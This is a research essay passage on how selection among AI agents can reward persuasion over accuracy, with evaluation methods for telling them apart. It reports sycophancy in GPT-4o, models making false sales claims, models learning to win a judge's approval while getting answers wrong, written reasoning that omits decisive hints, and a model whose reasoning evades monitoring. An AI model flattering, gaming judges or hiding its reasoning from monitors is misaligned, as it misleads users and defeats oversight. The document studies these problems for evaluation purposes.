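OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of selection by users. The first was in training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

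In the second stage, before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version. They seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests also looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would change the fitness score, and it might help if people tire of flattery. But a person can be satisfied with wrong advice for years. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which describes its explanation of the causes as an early assessment.

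### Does competition favour selfish AI systems?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will tend to produce AI systems with undesirable traits. AI systems vary, and companies and users copy the successful ones. Systems that pursue their own interests with little regard for people may persist better, so they could become common over time. If they are also more intelligent than people, people could lose control of the future.

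"Selfish" here describes what a system does, whatever its motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of AI systems that help people build successors that are more intelligent and harder to understand. People get a better product but have less control over how it works.

Lewontin's conditions alone do not establish that selfishness will spread among AI systems, because they do not specify which traits will spread. Selfishness will spread only if selfish systems leave more copies than others.

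The experiments above provide some support for this. Selfish instructions spread in Willis and colleagues' large groups, but users had told those assistants to be selfish on their behalf. El and Zou's models made false claims that helped the seller. Neither experiment showed an AI system gaining at its own user's expense. The GPT-4o episode comes closer, because the model won approval by flattering the users it might harm.

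One objection to Hendrycks is that developers breed their systems deliberately. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile, and a company can likewise select for honesty and obedience. But selecting for one trait can change others, as in the earlier example of milk yield and fertility.

OpenAI had already published guidelines that its models shouldn't flatter users. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, who found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. OpenAI noticed the problem within days, restored the old version and said that such behaviour could block future launches. The developer's control therefore worked, but only after the release, and a fault less obvious than flattery could have spread for much longer.

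Developers' safeguards are also uneven. OpenAI's commercial service rejected the election material El and Zou tried to use to train a model, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

Buyers can also protect themselves by checking what sellers tell them, which neither Ying and colleagues' client nor El and Zou's readers could do. A real client could ask for references or write the deadline into the contract. How much this helps depends on the product. A customer can compare prices before buying, and will find out whether a watch case is silicone when it arrives. But someone who follows an AI system's investment advice may never learn whether the reasoning was good, because an investment can make money even if the argument for it was bad. Competition should therefore reward sound reasoning more reliably in programming, where customers can run the code,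 than in giving advice.

Finally, a liar may lose customers or end up in court. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out long-term reputation, and Willis and colleagues call for reputation systems where many agents interact. Neither study tests how much reputation would help. Reputation deters lying only if customers discover the lie and can recognise the liar later, so an AI agent that can start again under a new name has little to lose.

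Legal enforcement has a similar problem with detection. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and El and Zou think the invented silicone could count as one. But they note that companies may bear responsibility for such harm only if a court finds them liable, which requires somebody to notice the false claim first. At the rate they measured for Qwen after training, an inspector would need to read about 80 sales pitches to find one that misrepresents its product.

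## Can competition be arranged so that being right pays?

Competitors gained by lying in the contests above because clients and readers chose before anyone had checked the claims. A developer can reward accuracy instead by waiting until the facts are known. This is easiest with forecasts, because the outcome eventually shows how good they were. One rule for rewarding forecasts even turns selection into the standard mathematical method of learning from evidence.

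### Selection as Bayes' rule

Each agent has a share of some resource, such as money, computing time or places in the population, and gives an event a probability. Once the outcome is in, the developer multiplies each agent's share by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

new share = old share × (probability the agent gave to the outcome) / (share-weighted average of these probabilities)

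Suppose three agents start with equal shares and give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the event happens. They then make the same forecasts for a second event, which does not happen, so the multipliers in that round are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7.

| Forecast | Share at the start | After the first event happens | After the second event fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
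| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

The boldest agent leads after one success and comes last after one failure. If the agents repeat these forecasts for twenty events and twelve of them happen, the agent that forecast 0.6 ends up with 98% of the resource.

Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a hypothesis after some evidence, is the same formula with "probability of the hypothesis" in place of "share". Shalizi (2009) shows the equivalence in an appendix to *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. Harper (2009) matches the formulas term by term in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*. The population before selection corresponds to the prior beliefs, fitness to the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and the population after selection to the updated beliefs.

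A betting pool does this calculation automatically. Each of the three agents splits $100 between "yes" and "no" in proportion to its forecast, so they put $90, $60 and $30 on "yes". When the event happens, the $300 pool goes to the "yes" bets in proportion to their size, so the agents receive $150, $100 and $50, which match the shares in the table.

The best argument for this kind of competition is that the population predicts almost as well as its best member, without anyone knowing in advance which member that is. The population's forecast is the share-weighted average of its agents' forecasts. It gave 0.6 to the first outcome and 0.3 to the second, so it gave 0.18 to the pair. The agents gave the pair 0.09, 0.24 and 0.21, which also average 0.18. This equality holds for any number of events, so a population of a million agents with equal starting shares always gives the full record at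 least a millionth of the probability that its best agent gave it. Over a thousand events, that is an average loss of at most about 1.4% per event.

Shalizi also showed that when every agent is wrong, under certain conditions selection favours the agents closest to the truth. If the event in the example happens 80% of the time, the agent that gives it a probability of 0.9 takes over, although it is overconfident.

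Good predictions can still come from a wrong picture of the world. In one of Shalizi's examples, a source produces 0s and 1s, and the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The hypotheses in the population all treat every sequence as possible. Selection shifts towards hypotheses with longer and longer memories, and the population's predictions converge on the correct ones. But every hypothesis still gives some probability to a single 1 between two 0s, which never occurs. Selection cannot correct this error because it only chooses among the existing hypotheses, and none of them rules that sequence out.

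The equivalence holds only under narrow conditions. Harper points out that an agent's fitness in evolution may depend on the rest of the population, while in Bayes' rule the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis doesn't depend on its rivals. Contests before a judge don't meet this condition because each agent's success depends on its opponent, as in the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. New variation also breaks the equivalence. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) shows that selection alone is a Bayesian update and that mutation then moves the population away from the result.

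*Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) raises a more basic objection, that the analogy is little more than "a match of labels" and gives no real insight into selection. This is a fair criticism in biology, where nature determines fitness. It matters less for a developer, who can set an agent's fitness equal to the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred.

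### Scores that reward honest forecasts

An agent that knows the payment rule may misreport its beliefs. *Proper scoring rules*, which meteorologists developed in the 1950s, remove the incentive to do so. The best known is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an agent believes that rain has a probability of 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it expects a penalty of

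0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If it reports 0.95, it expects

0.7 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725

The exaggeration adds a penalty of 0.0625, the square of the 0.25 gap between the report and the belief. Any such gap adds a penalty, so the best strategy is to report the actual belief.

The logarithm of the probability an agent gave to the actual outcome is also a proper score. Bayes' rule uses this score, since multiplying an agent's share by that probability adds their logarithms. It penalizes extreme mistakes much more than the Brier score does. An agent that gives probability 0 to something that happens loses its whole share and can never recover.

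Proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two forecasts, 0.9 and 0.51. The Brier score ranks 0.51 higher, while the spherical rule, also a proper score, ranks 0.9 higher. A developer who picks a score therefore also decides which errors matter most.

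### Why picking only the top scorer rewards boldness

Proper scores reward honest forecasts when each forecaster is paid its own score. Many contests instead give one prize to the top scorer, and many evolutionary systems keep only the top scorers as parents. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who care about their rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

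Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results built one model of the games and another of his rivals' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

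Selection can produce the same result among agents with no strategy. Suppose 100 agents forecast three independent events that each have a probability of 0.7. Ninety-nine of them report 0.7, and one mutant reports 1 every time. The mutant's expected Brier penalty is 0.30 per event, compared with 0.21 for the others. But 34% of the time all three events happen, and the mutant comes first with a perfect score. Otherwise the other 99 tie for first. The mutant is therefore about fifty times as likely to be the top scorer as any one of its better-calibrated rivals. Longer tests greatly reduce this problem. With 100 events, the mutant's chance of coming first falls well below one in a thousand.

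But longer tests don't fully restore the incentive to be honest. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. There are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many possible winners, so some different reports must produce the same winner.

Their repair is a lottery weighted by accuracy. With *n* forecasters and a proper score that runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), each one's chance of winning is

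1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

Suppose the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty and the second forecaster reports 0.9. The first forecaster now has, by her own beliefs, a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 0.8 and 49.4% if she exaggerates to 0.95.

This lottery rewards honest forecasts but selects only weakly for accuracy. With *n* forecasters, none can have more than a 2/*n* chance of winning, so even a perfect one among a hundred wins at most 2% of the time. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honesty picks the more accurate forecaster more often. With many events, they suggest holding a separate lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance of picking the best forecaster then approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but only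 if the events are independent, since copies of the same event add no information.

The lottery suits a bred population better than it suits a prize contest, because a population has many places to fill. If a developer holds the lottery once for each of *n* places, each agent can expect

1 + (own score − average score of the others)

offspring. Accurate agents then spread gradually, and a lucky guess can't make one agent the parent of the whole next generation.

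### A market of mathematical reasoners

Forecasting contests test beliefs about events, but much reasoning concerns what follows from facts people already know. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this kind of reasoning, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be just as certain of everything those axioms imply, including the 87,653rd digit of π.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary stock market to handle such questions. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the market's probability for the statement. A slow program keeps proving theorems, which gradually settles some of the bets.

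The traders are computer programs that must run in a reasonable (polynomial) time. The market is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. This one condition has many consequences:

- The price of every statement settles down to a limit. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.
- The market learns patterns long before the proofs arrive. If a trader can quickly identify a set of statements that all turn out to be true, it can buy them while they are cheap, unless their prices have already risen.
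- When the digits of π are too hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- No price settles at 0 or $1 unless the theory can refute or prove the statement.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give a program that produces such prices. It works through a list of every possible efficient trader and gives less weight to those further down. Each trader has a budget, and the program scales down any trade that could lose more than the trader has left. It then combines all the trades and looks for prices at which together they would gain almost nothing.

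Traders in this population gain and lose influence with their wealth, as in Baum's "Hayek" economy, but they never reproduce, because every possible trader is already on the list. Including every possible trader makes the guarantees possible, but it also makes the method far too slow to be practical. Each trader starts with half the weight of the one before it on the list, so even an excellent trader in thousandth place starts with less than one part in 10³⁰⁰ of the total.

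Garrabrant and colleagues call the method "ultimately impractical". They prove that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a provable statement. If a program could calculate this deadline, it could search for a proof while watching for a price that was too low after the deadline. One of the two would always turn up, revealing whether the statement had a proof, and logicians have shown that no program can do this for every statement. Their work therefore shows that a market can in principle reward good reasoning about mathematics, but not that any market will do so quickly enough to be useful.

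### When markets favour accurate traders

Economists have asked a similar question about ordinary markets. The *market selection hypothesis* holds that traders with accurate beliefs gradually take wealth from the others until only accurate traders matter. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found conditions under which this is true. Their later review, *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), lists three:

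- Markets are *complete*, which means that people can trade on every possible outcome.
- All traders are equally patient.
- The economy's total consumption stays within limits.

When these conditions hold, the market favours traders who learn by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs don't exclude the truth. Among those traders, it favours the ones with fewer unknown quantities to estimate.

If nobody offers a bet against a false claim, a trader who knows it is false can't profit from knowing it. Patience also matters, because wealth depends on spending as well as winning. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, and two traders bet on it in a pool like the one above. One estimates its probability at 0.6 and the other at 0.5. The first trader's accuracy increases its wealth by about 2% per round relative to the second's. But if the first spends 5% of its wealth each round and the second spends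 only 1%, the first falls behind by about 2% per round.

Even accurate and patient traders may lose out. Massari finds that when there are very many traders, attitudes to risk also affect survival, and the market can select against traders with correct beliefs. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes another of Massari's cases, in which lucky traders become richer than smart ones but prices still reflect the available information. In that case, a developer could use the population's combined forecast but would have no good reason to copy its richest agent.

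### Fining errors or charging for thought

Computation is an AI agent's main expense, and careful reasoning uses more of it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a market charges for either computation or careful reasoning, but not both. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

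Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for each wrong answer, while the other had no fine for errors but charged one unit for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and the language model rewrote that survivor's prompt for a new agent. The agents never learned the rules or their own results, so they couldn't plan around them.

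A third condition had no payments and no selection. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also chosen at random. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
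| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Fining agents for errors produced prompts such as "Double-check your calculations". Charging them for tokens produced prompts such as "Silence is mandatory", and the agents were nearly always wrong. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

Accuracy also rose in the control without selection, by 29 points, so selection may not account for all of the 57-point rise in the market with fines. Pilgrim and colleagues found that the control's rise was not statistically significant, but they can't rule out that rewriting alone tends to make prompts more thorough. The difference between the 94% accuracy reached in the market with fines and the 67% reached in the control is significant, and is better evidence of what selection added. It may understate the effect, because the control replaced two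 agents per round and so had more rewriting than the market with fines, which replaced only 0.74. In the market that charged for tokens, selection lowered accuracy despite any tendency of rewriting to make prompts more thorough.

Real customers usually care about both cost and accuracy, a combination Pilgrim and colleagues leave to future work. In their results, the accurate agents used on average 283 more tokens and made 0.84 fewer errors per answer than the careless ones. If each token cost one unit, accuracy would pay when each error cost more than roughly 337 units. A fine of 500 would be enough if an inspector caught at least two-thirds of the errors. If the inspector caught only a tenth, the fine would have to be about 3,400.

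The study used one model and one kind of problem, and its agents did not trade with one another. It still shows that selection can make a population much more or much less accurate, depending on what the market charges for. The fine worked because a program could check every answer.

Some proposals assume such a checker. *Formal Design Schema for a Bayesian Evolutionary Swarm-Based Artificial Intelligence System* (Wright, 2025) describes a population of agents that each update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The agents compete in pairs, and the results change their ratings. Agents with high enough ratings produce offspring with slightly altered initial beliefs, and those with low ratings die out.

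In Wright's proposal, a "truth oracle" outside the population scores the agents. The design assumes that this oracle already has the right answers, although Wright writes that truth in the system is "not assumed, but earned". Cryptographic records would let outsiders check that nobody had altered the agents' histories, but not whether the oracle's verdicts were correct. DebateQD's score for helping the judge also requires an answer key. Wright's proposal is one of several ways to use such a key where one exists, but it doesn't explain how to build the oracle without one.

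### Questions that never resolve

Many important questions never get an answer that could settle a bet. A city that builds a tram line will not find out what its traffic would have been like with more buses instead. No future event will show whether a rich country owes more to its own poor or to poorer people abroad.

Other questions resolve too late. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 for every question in a series, and one agent forecasts 0.7 while another forecasts 0.6. Under the Bayesian rule, it takes about 107 resolved questions before the first agent typically has ten times the second's share. That is three and a half months of daily weather forecasts, but more than a thousand years if the agents forecast each decade's average temperature. Asking about many regions at once would help less than the number of regions suggests, because their temperatures rise and fall together.

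A developer could let agents sell their bets before the question resolves, so that selection doesn't have to wait for the answer. But an agent could then profit by predicting what other agents will pay. Selection would depend on those agents' judgment, and a persuasive falsehood can raise the price they will pay just as evidence can.

Competition can still make prices consistent when nobody learns the answer. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction covers even statements that nobody can prove or refute. The method values a trader's shares under every combination of true and false that the proofs so far allow. If a statement costs 50 cents and its opposite costs 40, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and hold shares worth $1 whichever is true. Traders who exploit such gaps push the two prices towards a total of $1. But prices of 80 and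 20 cents total $1, and so do prices of 20 and 80, so trades of this kind can't show which pair is closer to the truth.

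## How would one test whether the reasoning has improved?

Prices, ratings and win rates come from the competition, so they can't show whether a population reasons better than it used to. Suppose a developer has bred debaters for twenty generations, and the best one now wins far more often than its ancestors did. It may reason better, it may have learned to please the judge, or it may have been lucky in the last round.

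### Luck and the winner's score

Suppose 20 candidates are equally good, and each would get 70% of all possible questions right. The developer tests each one on a different set of 60 questions. The scores have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60), or 5.9 points. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 81% even though it is no better than the others, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

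The inflation is smaller if all the candidates answer the same 60 questions, because an easy set raises every score and gives no candidate an advantage. If half of the variance in the scores comes from this shared luck, the winner scores about 78%. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that real differences in ability can only reduce the inflation.

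Testing the winner on held-out questions removes this selection bias. The winner scores 70% on average on new questions, because they weren't used to choose it. This works only once, though. If a developer tests ten winners on the same held-out questions and reports the best result, those questions have been used for selection too.

Public leaderboards use shared questions, so their inflation is usually modest. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that first-place scores on 14 benchmarks were inflated by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, with 173 systems and 500 tasks, was 0.9 points, but seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than the estimated inflation.

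Systems that improve themselves often use far fewer questions and reuse them in every generation. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

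The reported progress can be entirely false. When Hu and Tang started a newer model from an already good instruction, the runs with 16 questions showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and stayed the same on the second. Scoring the first and last instructions on just 64 unused questions removed the bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

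### Approval against accuracy

To tell whether a debater reasons better or has only learned to please the judge, evaluators need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Held-out questions alone are not enough, because a debater that has learned to please the judge will please it on new questions too. Evaluators can base the questions on texts that only the debaters see, as Reedi and colleagues did. If the judge already knows the answers, it can ignore the arguments, and the test then measures only what the judge knows.

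Each competitor should argue both sides of every question, because some answers are easier to defend than others. It should also speak first in half of its debates. Every generation should face the same opponents, such as debaters saved from the first generation. If the members of each generation only debate one another, their average win rate is always 50%, however much they change.

Let *w*(right) be a competitor's win rate when it defends right answers and *w*(wrong) its win rate when it defends wrong ones. The judge decides correctly when the competitor wins with a right answer or loses with a wrong one, so

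approval = (*w*(right) + *w*(wrong)) / 2

judge accuracy = (*w*(right) + 1 − *w*(wrong)) / 2

These invented figures show why the developer needs both.

| Population | Wins with right answers | Wins with wrong answers | Approval | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Later, better at showing what is true | 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Later, more persuasive on both sides | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
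| Later, better at defending falsehoods | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

The three later populations have the same approval, so the developer can't distinguish them using a fitness score based on wins. The developer should therefore plot approval and judge accuracy for every generation. If approval rises while accuracy stays flat or falls, selection is favouring persuasion.

When candidates write single answers without an opponent, the developer can compare the share of answers the judge approves with the share that are correct. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) did this with two small models learning school mathematics. Their only reward was the approval of a judge that saw the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results on 200 held-out problems before training and after 150 steps. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

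| Model | Judge | Answers approved | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Approval rose in every case, but accuracy did not. Larger judges from the same family limited the damage but didn't prevent it. The largest judge approved one solution in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

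Accuracy can also mislead if the share of right answers changes. A judge that approves everything is correct 90% of the time when 90% of the answers are right. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is near zero when the verdicts carry no information. The correlation fell steadily in training without a critic.

Counting wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately also helps. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges err mostly by approving wrong solutions. In an evolving population, these errors do more harm than wrong rejections because selection copies whatever the judge approves.

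### Controls

Even if accuracy rises along with approval, selection may not be the cause, because rewriting alone can improve prompts. This may have happened in the simulated market's control, which had no selection. The developer should therefore run a second population in which a program makes the same number of altered copies but picks the parents at random.

Another control is to test a candidate that hasn't changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, on a setting that should make it repeat its answers. It seemed to have learned six problems and forgotten nine. Most of these changes came from how the server grouped requests. On a harder set, the model failed 25 problems in all 128 attempts at each, then solved seven of them at least once in another 128 attempts. An improvement counts only if it is larger than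 changes like these.

The judge's verdicts can also vary between runs. *OSReward* (2026) reports that rerunning the same judge on the same input reversed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. Evaluators should measure this rate for their own judge before drawing conclusions from a few changed verdicts.

A third control uses the same amount of computing for repeated sampling. The original debater writes many arguments for each question, and the judge picks the best. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier studies of evolved agents for omitting this comparison and for reporting results on the same tasks that guided the search.

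The evaluators should also use a new judge that took no part in selection. If only the old judge's approval has risen, the population has adapted to that judge's quirks. If both judges approve more, the arguments may be better or the judges may share a weakness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes wrong answers that had evolved to satisfy one judge and also fooled judges from other model families. A panel of judges from three families, whose approval had to be unanimous, still passed 55% of these answers, so evaluators also need to test on questions with known answers.

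Finally, the developer can run the same procedure but reward correct answers, to see whether the procedure could have improved accuracy at all. When Wang did this, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so using the judge's approval as the reward was the reason it had not improved before. The smaller model made no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers. Its flat accuracy under the largest judge may therefore reflect the short training rather than a fault in that judge.

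### How many questions and runs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in judge accuracy from 75% to 80%. By the usual standards, the test should find a real rise of this size 80% of the time, and should report a difference that doesn't exist only 5% of the time. If each population answers its own questions, each needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

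where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. This comes to about 1,100 questions, so 1,200 would leave a margin for questions that turn out to be faulty. With only 100 questions per population, the same test could reliably detect nothing smaller than a rise from 75% to 90%.

Testing both populations on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because some questions are hard for everyone and that difficulty cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the two scores question by question. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 550 questions are enough.

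Related questions widen the margin of error. When Miller accounted for one reading test asking many questions about each passage, the margin tripled. Debates raise the same problem, since arguing both sides in both orders produces four verdicts on the same question. Evaluators should average the four and count them as one result. Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that the margins reported in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

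Extra questions can't make up for too few evolutionary runs. The debaters at the end of a run may all descend from one lucky ancestor, so testing them on a thousand questions would measure their ability precisely but not show whether the method would work again. Xu, Yan and colleagues found that in one run, a training method lost 0.55 problems for each one it gained, while in another it lost 1.53. They recommend at least three runs. Three can reveal a large disagreement between runs, but detecting a small average difference between selection and its controls would take many more.

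### Grading the steps

A debater can also lead the judge to the right answer with a bad argument. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models often reach correct answers to mathematics problems through flawed reasoning. Someone has to grade the arguments themselves to find out whether they have improved.

Evaluators usually look for the first wrong step. Suppose an argument adds up three rents, gets £2,400 instead of £2,500, and then correctly doubles that figure. Graders could disagree about whether the doubling is right, since the method is sound but the result is false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives this as the reason for marking only the first error instead of every step. Evaluators can then compare how many arguments in each generation contain an error, and how far those arguments get before the first one.

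Evaluators also need to test the graders. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses ProcessBench, a set of solutions to mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty, with each solution marked with the position of its first error or as error-free. Without the error-free solutions, a grader that objects to everything would look good. In other subjects, evaluators can plant a mistake in a sound argument and see whether the grader finds it.

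Model graders miss many errors. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it approved 80% of correct solutions. At that threshold, the judges also approved between 16% and 56% of wrong ones. After training against the judges, the share of wrong solutions they approved was between 47% and 99%. These were small models judging final answers in school mathematics, and today's best models would probably do better. But *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* suggests that language models judge single steps less reliably as the reasoning becomes more complex, and people most need help with complex arguments.

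Evaluators can also alter a premise. Suppose a model argues that a town should repair its bridge before its library because ambulances use the bridge. If the evaluators change the case so that the ambulances take another road, a good reasoner should reconsider or give another reason that is strong enough. If the model reaches the same conclusion with the same confidence, that conclusion probably depended little on the ambulances. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the mayor's name, should not affect the conclusion. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test of this kind and also proposes using it in training.

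The last test is to try the debaters on new subjects. Debaters bred on history questions should also do better in chemistry if they have learned to check whether their evidence supports their claim, but not if they have only picked up facts about history. The test has to measure accuracy, because a confident manner that wins approval in history will probably win it in chemistry too.

### Whether the written reasoning drove the answer

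Grading the steps is enough if the developer wants good arguments, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it. It isn't enough if the developer plans to trust the model with new questions, because a model may choose its answer for one reason and write down another. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. This is strong evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out a decisive influence. But the hints are artificial, so the rate may not apply to ordinary questions.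 *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, and that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

Other tests interfere with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several from earlier research:

- The model answers without writing any reasoning. If the answer is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
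- Researchers insert a mistake into the reasoning. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should often change.
- Researchers replace the reasoning with meaningless text. If the answer survives, the content of the reasoning didn't produce it.

A model that corrects an inserted mistake will also keep its answer, so the second test needs to check what the model writes after the mistake.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) combines ideas like these into three conditions. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the question that affected the answer, and changing it must change the answer. The hint experiments show reasoning that fails the second condition, and the inserted mistakes test the third.

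A model's written reasoning seems to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 research that supports this, and a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Evaluators should therefore use questions that the model can't answer without working them out, since on easy ones the written steps may not reflect how it got the answer.

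Faithfulness may also get worse as models become more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, because the model had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found that the model broke safety restrictions less often overall.

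A developer should keep the grades for reasoning out of the fitness score. Otherwise the population will adapt to the grader as it does to a judge, and the grades will stop being an independent test.

### When the evaluators don't know the answers

When the correct answers are unknown, evaluators can't measure a judge's accuracy, but they can measure how much its verdicts depend on who is arguing. Two debaters argue a question and then swap sides. If the same debater wins both times, the verdict depended on the debater rather than the answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) pitted strong advocates against weak ones in legal cases decided by model judges. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of contests, depending on the judge.

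A developer can match each generation against the first and count how often the newer debater wins when arguing both sides of the same question. If the count rises, the debaters have become better at winning regardless of which answer is correct. A low count is less informative, because a judge may choose the same answer every time out of prejudice rather than because it is correct.

Altering premises and looking for the first wrong step don't require an answer key either. A reader can see that the case for a tram line counts the same passengers twice without knowing what traffic would have been with more buses. Looking for the first wrong step may be the most useful of the remaining tests, but it finds only the errors the reader can notice. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* offers a way to train a model to grade steps without human labels. But the training relies on a language model's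 own judgment, so the grader may well miss the same errors as that model.

The developer can also mix questions with known answers among the open ones, and stop breeding when judge accuracy on the questions with known answers begins to fall. That accuracy will be slightly inflated because the developer used it to choose the stopping point, so the developer should check the result on a second set of questions with known answers.

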